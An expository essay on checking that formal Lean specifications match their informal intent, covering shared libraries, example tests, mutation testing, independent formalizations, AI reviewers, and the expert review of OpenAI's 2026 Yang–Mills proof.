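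The rule is harder to write when the answer is a formula. Suppose a problem asks for all functions f on the integers that satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The useful answer is "all functions of the form f(x) = cx". The answer "all functions that satisfy the equation" describes the same functions. Both are valid definitions in Lean, but a mathematician learns more from the first.

### Ways to reduce what people must read

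The simplest proposal is to write short statements that rely on a shared library whose definitions many experts have already reviewed. Problems for a public leaderboard run by Lean should use mostly existing definitions from Mathlib, with perhaps a page or two of additions. Reviewers then have to read only the additions and the statement.

This doesn't work yet for all of mathematics. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have checked all these definitions carefully, and describes the proof itself as by far the best evidence that they are right.

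According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a certain list. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and unprovable. But a definition that accidentally admitted extra groups would weaken the theorem without making it false, so a proof is no evidence against that kind of error.

The writer of a specification can also test it by listing examples that it must accept and others that it must reject. For sorting, it should accept 1, 3, 3 as the result for 3, 1, 3 and reject the four bad outputs in the table. A reader can confirm these examples without understanding the formal notation. However, someone has to think of the right examples. Tests without repeated numbers would not have distinguished the last two rows.

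One way to test a formal mathematical statement is to try to prove it. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, includes 200 Lean statements with a blank for the answer. For solved yes-or-no questions, its automated tests fill in the right answer and then the wrong one, and each time try to prove or refute the resulting statement. An easy proof with the wrong answer would show that the statement is faulty. The tests proved and refuted nothing, which rules out only errors that simple automation can exploit. The evidence is stronger for 50 of the solved problems, where a full proof or a recomputed certificate confirmed the statement with its known answer.

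A tool can also test a specification by mutating the program it describes, which means making small changes and rerunning the verifier after each one. If the specification for a sorting program requires only ascending order, a changed program that drops the last number still passes, and the programmer learns that the specification is missing a requirement. Fonseca and colleagues mutated a program by hand when they switched off IronFleet's filter for duplicate requests. Some changes don't affect what a program does, so a person has to check each one that passes. Mutation also cannot expose a mistake that the program and the specification share. If both use descending order by mistake, the verifier will reject every change that affects the output, and the specification will look strict.

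Independent formalizations can catch some of these mistakes. Two people formalize the same requirement separately, and then someone tries to prove that the two versions are equivalent. One might define sorting by counting how often each number occurs, and the other by requiring that, for every k, the first k numbers of the output be the k smallest in the input. If one of them had chosen descending order, the proof would fail.

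The drawback is the extra work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a "perfect set", which the first version of ProofNet defined in terms of its limit points. A later version uses Mathlib's own definition. Mathematicians move freely between the two definitions on paper, but in Lean someone must first prove that they agree. Two specifications may also agree because both authors made the same mistake, such as forgetting the bank's pending payments.

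AI can review specifications too, by comparing the formal and informal versions or by translating the formal one back into ordinary language for a person to read. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two models 92 problems with known errors and asked about six types of error in each, for a total of 552 questions. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were right. These rates imply about 320 warnings, about 77 of them correct, and about 8 missed errors, so a person would still have to examine more than half of the 552 questions. The models did best when a condition was missing or a definition was wrong, and worst when the formal version subtly misrepresented the problem.

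Newer models are probably better at this. But if the model that reviews a specification resembles the one that wrote it, both may miss the case where a natural number is 0, and a low error rate on benchmarks would not reveal this shared mistake. Using AI to attack a specification avoids part of the problem, because people can check evidence such as Aristotle's trivial proof for themselves.

Some errors are easy to prevent. Lean can treat an undeclared name as a new variable that stands for anything, so a typo may change a statement without warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off so that Lean reports an error instead.

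### What the Yang–Mills reviewers had to judge

In autumn 2026 five experts reviewed a proof by OpenAI that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and giving it a sound mathematical basis was a famous open problem. The written proof had 1,147 pages (Lausson 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), and there was also a version in Lean.

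Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the Lean proof is valid, so the reviewers did not need to follow all of those pages to find out. The hard question for the reviewers was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In an earlier statement, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions and the problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean version matched the informal treatment.

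Unlike most reviewers, they could ask someone who wrote the informal original what it meant. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, a well-known prose account of the problem, with Witten.

The review found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues did not describe the weakness in their statement, but a theorem would be too weak if, for example, it claimed only that some quantum theory satisfies a general list of axioms. A theory of particles that never interact could satisfy those axioms, much as an empty list satisfies the first sorting specification.

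The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The construction was already good enough, and only the theorem offered as evidence was too weak.

The reviewers also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. No formal specification covered credit, although it mattered to the physicists and mathematicians whose work OpenAI had used.

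Mathematicians had criticized the committee for withholding the proof during the review. Douglas and colleagues replied that the gap and the missing credit were good reasons to withhold such material for a short, fixed period, so that it can be published with an account of what it establishes. But they did not think a committee should set that policy for itself. On 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems they knew about.
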